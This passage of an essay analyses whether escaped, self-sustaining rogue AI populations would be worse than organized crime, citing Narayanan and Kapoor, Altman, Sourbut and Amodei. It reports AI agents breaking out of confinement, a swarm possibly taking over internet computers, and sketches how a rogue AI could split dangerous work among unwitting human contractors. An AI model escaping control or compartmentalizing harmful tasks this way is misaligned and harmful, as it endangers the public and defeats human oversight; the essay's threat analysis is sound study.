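Narayanan and Kapoor generally prefer *resilience*, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes, to *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread, and that relying on a few controlled models leaves everyone exposed if one of them leaks. Many of the measures they recommend, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections, would help whatever AI turns out to be like. They acknowledge that other measures, including releasing models that anyone can download, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would pursue these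 cautiously and be ready to change course.

Resilience can make it possible to recover from some harm that would otherwise be permanent, though it is hard to see how it could deal with harm that still rules recovery out. A country with spare transformers, stored food and factories that can quickly switch to making vaccines could recover from a disaster that would destroy a less prepared one. Some rogue AI populations would therefore be worse in kind than gangs only in a world that had neglected such preparations.

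Narayanan and Kapoor also object to estimates of AI risk in general. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of them. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by factors of ten or more. This objection applies fully to the 1 in 100,000 in the example, and also to any low estimate used to reassure the public.

Escaped systems may also fall behind. A copy that escaped in 2026 would not improve just because developers released better models in 2027, while police and banks could use the new ones. The defenders' advantage would disappear if rogue systems could steal new models or improve themselves, or if some new models also escaped.

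### Customers and hired hands

A rogue AI that is short of money and computing power may need customers and hired help, much as criminals do, and might then be unable to do anything worse than a gang could.

Relying on human helpers also restores some of the restraint the AI lacks, because a technician who realized she was growing a deadly virus would have strong reasons to stop.

A human helper might not realize what her work was for. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that no single step in an email fraud looks criminal, since the criminal purpose lies only in how the attacker combines the steps. A rogue AI could divide its work among human contractors in the same way. One would order equipment, another would rent a room and a third would post a parcel, each believing that the client was an ordinary company. If none of them knew the purpose, their own wish to live would give them no reason to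 refuse. Checks on the sale of dangerous materials would still catch some of these schemes.

### Living with rogue agents in 2026

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Politico in October that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he would not give up those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. He drew the line at the gravest dangers, such as a serious loss of control to AI.

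Altman's line falls in about the same place as the line between gangs and a rogue-AI population that is worse in kind. It is easier to draw when people commit the scams using AI. If escaped AI systems were committing them, the public would have to judge, partly from the scams themselves, how much control it had already lost.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes several things that news reports run together. AI agents have already broken into other people's computers and out of the places where their developers confined them. Sourbut describes a full escape, and rogue AIs infiltrating organizations, as hypothetical but perhaps close. He notes that ordinary break-ins cost the world trillions of dollars a year and calls this damage "largely manageable". That is a reasonable argument for staying calm about rogue agents that break into computers, but it is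 little guide to the harm from a lasting rogue population, which would require a full escape that has not yet happened.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is less willing to rely on managing the damage. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for the industry to improve AI models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He warned that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might take over computers across the internet. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reports that he thought this could happen in as little as six months, which would be March 2027. Such a takeover would be a disaster on a scale no gang has approached. Whether people could recover would depend on what the swarm did next and on how much of the economy still worked without those computers.

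Altman and Sourbut accept harms that resemble crime, and Amodei wants time to prevent other kinds of harm. Nobody in this exchange proposes living with a permanent population of escaped AI systems.

### What would make it a difference in kind

Even if rogue AIs have no stake in the host society, they would be worse in kind than organized crime only if all of the following were true.

1. Some of them could do damage from which society could not recover, or could become able to while still at large.
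2. They could do it with few enough partners, or with enough copies that act alike, and without human helpers who would refuse if they understood.
3. Defences could not make success so unlikely that even many attempts over many years would probably fail.
4. At least a few of the capable ones had goals that such damage would serve, or that made them indifferent to it, and neither fear of punishment nor the need to keep their machines running held them back.
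5. The population lasted long enough for a small yearly chance to add up.
6. Human criminals did not already pose the same danger.

Rogue AIs would be worse in kind than organized crime only if they could cause harm that people can't, or were much more likely than people to cause the same harm. If a new technology let any competent person make a disease that could kill billions, the people willing to use it, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", might outnumber the rogue AIs. Organized crime and ordinary murderers would then be as intolerable as rogue AIs.
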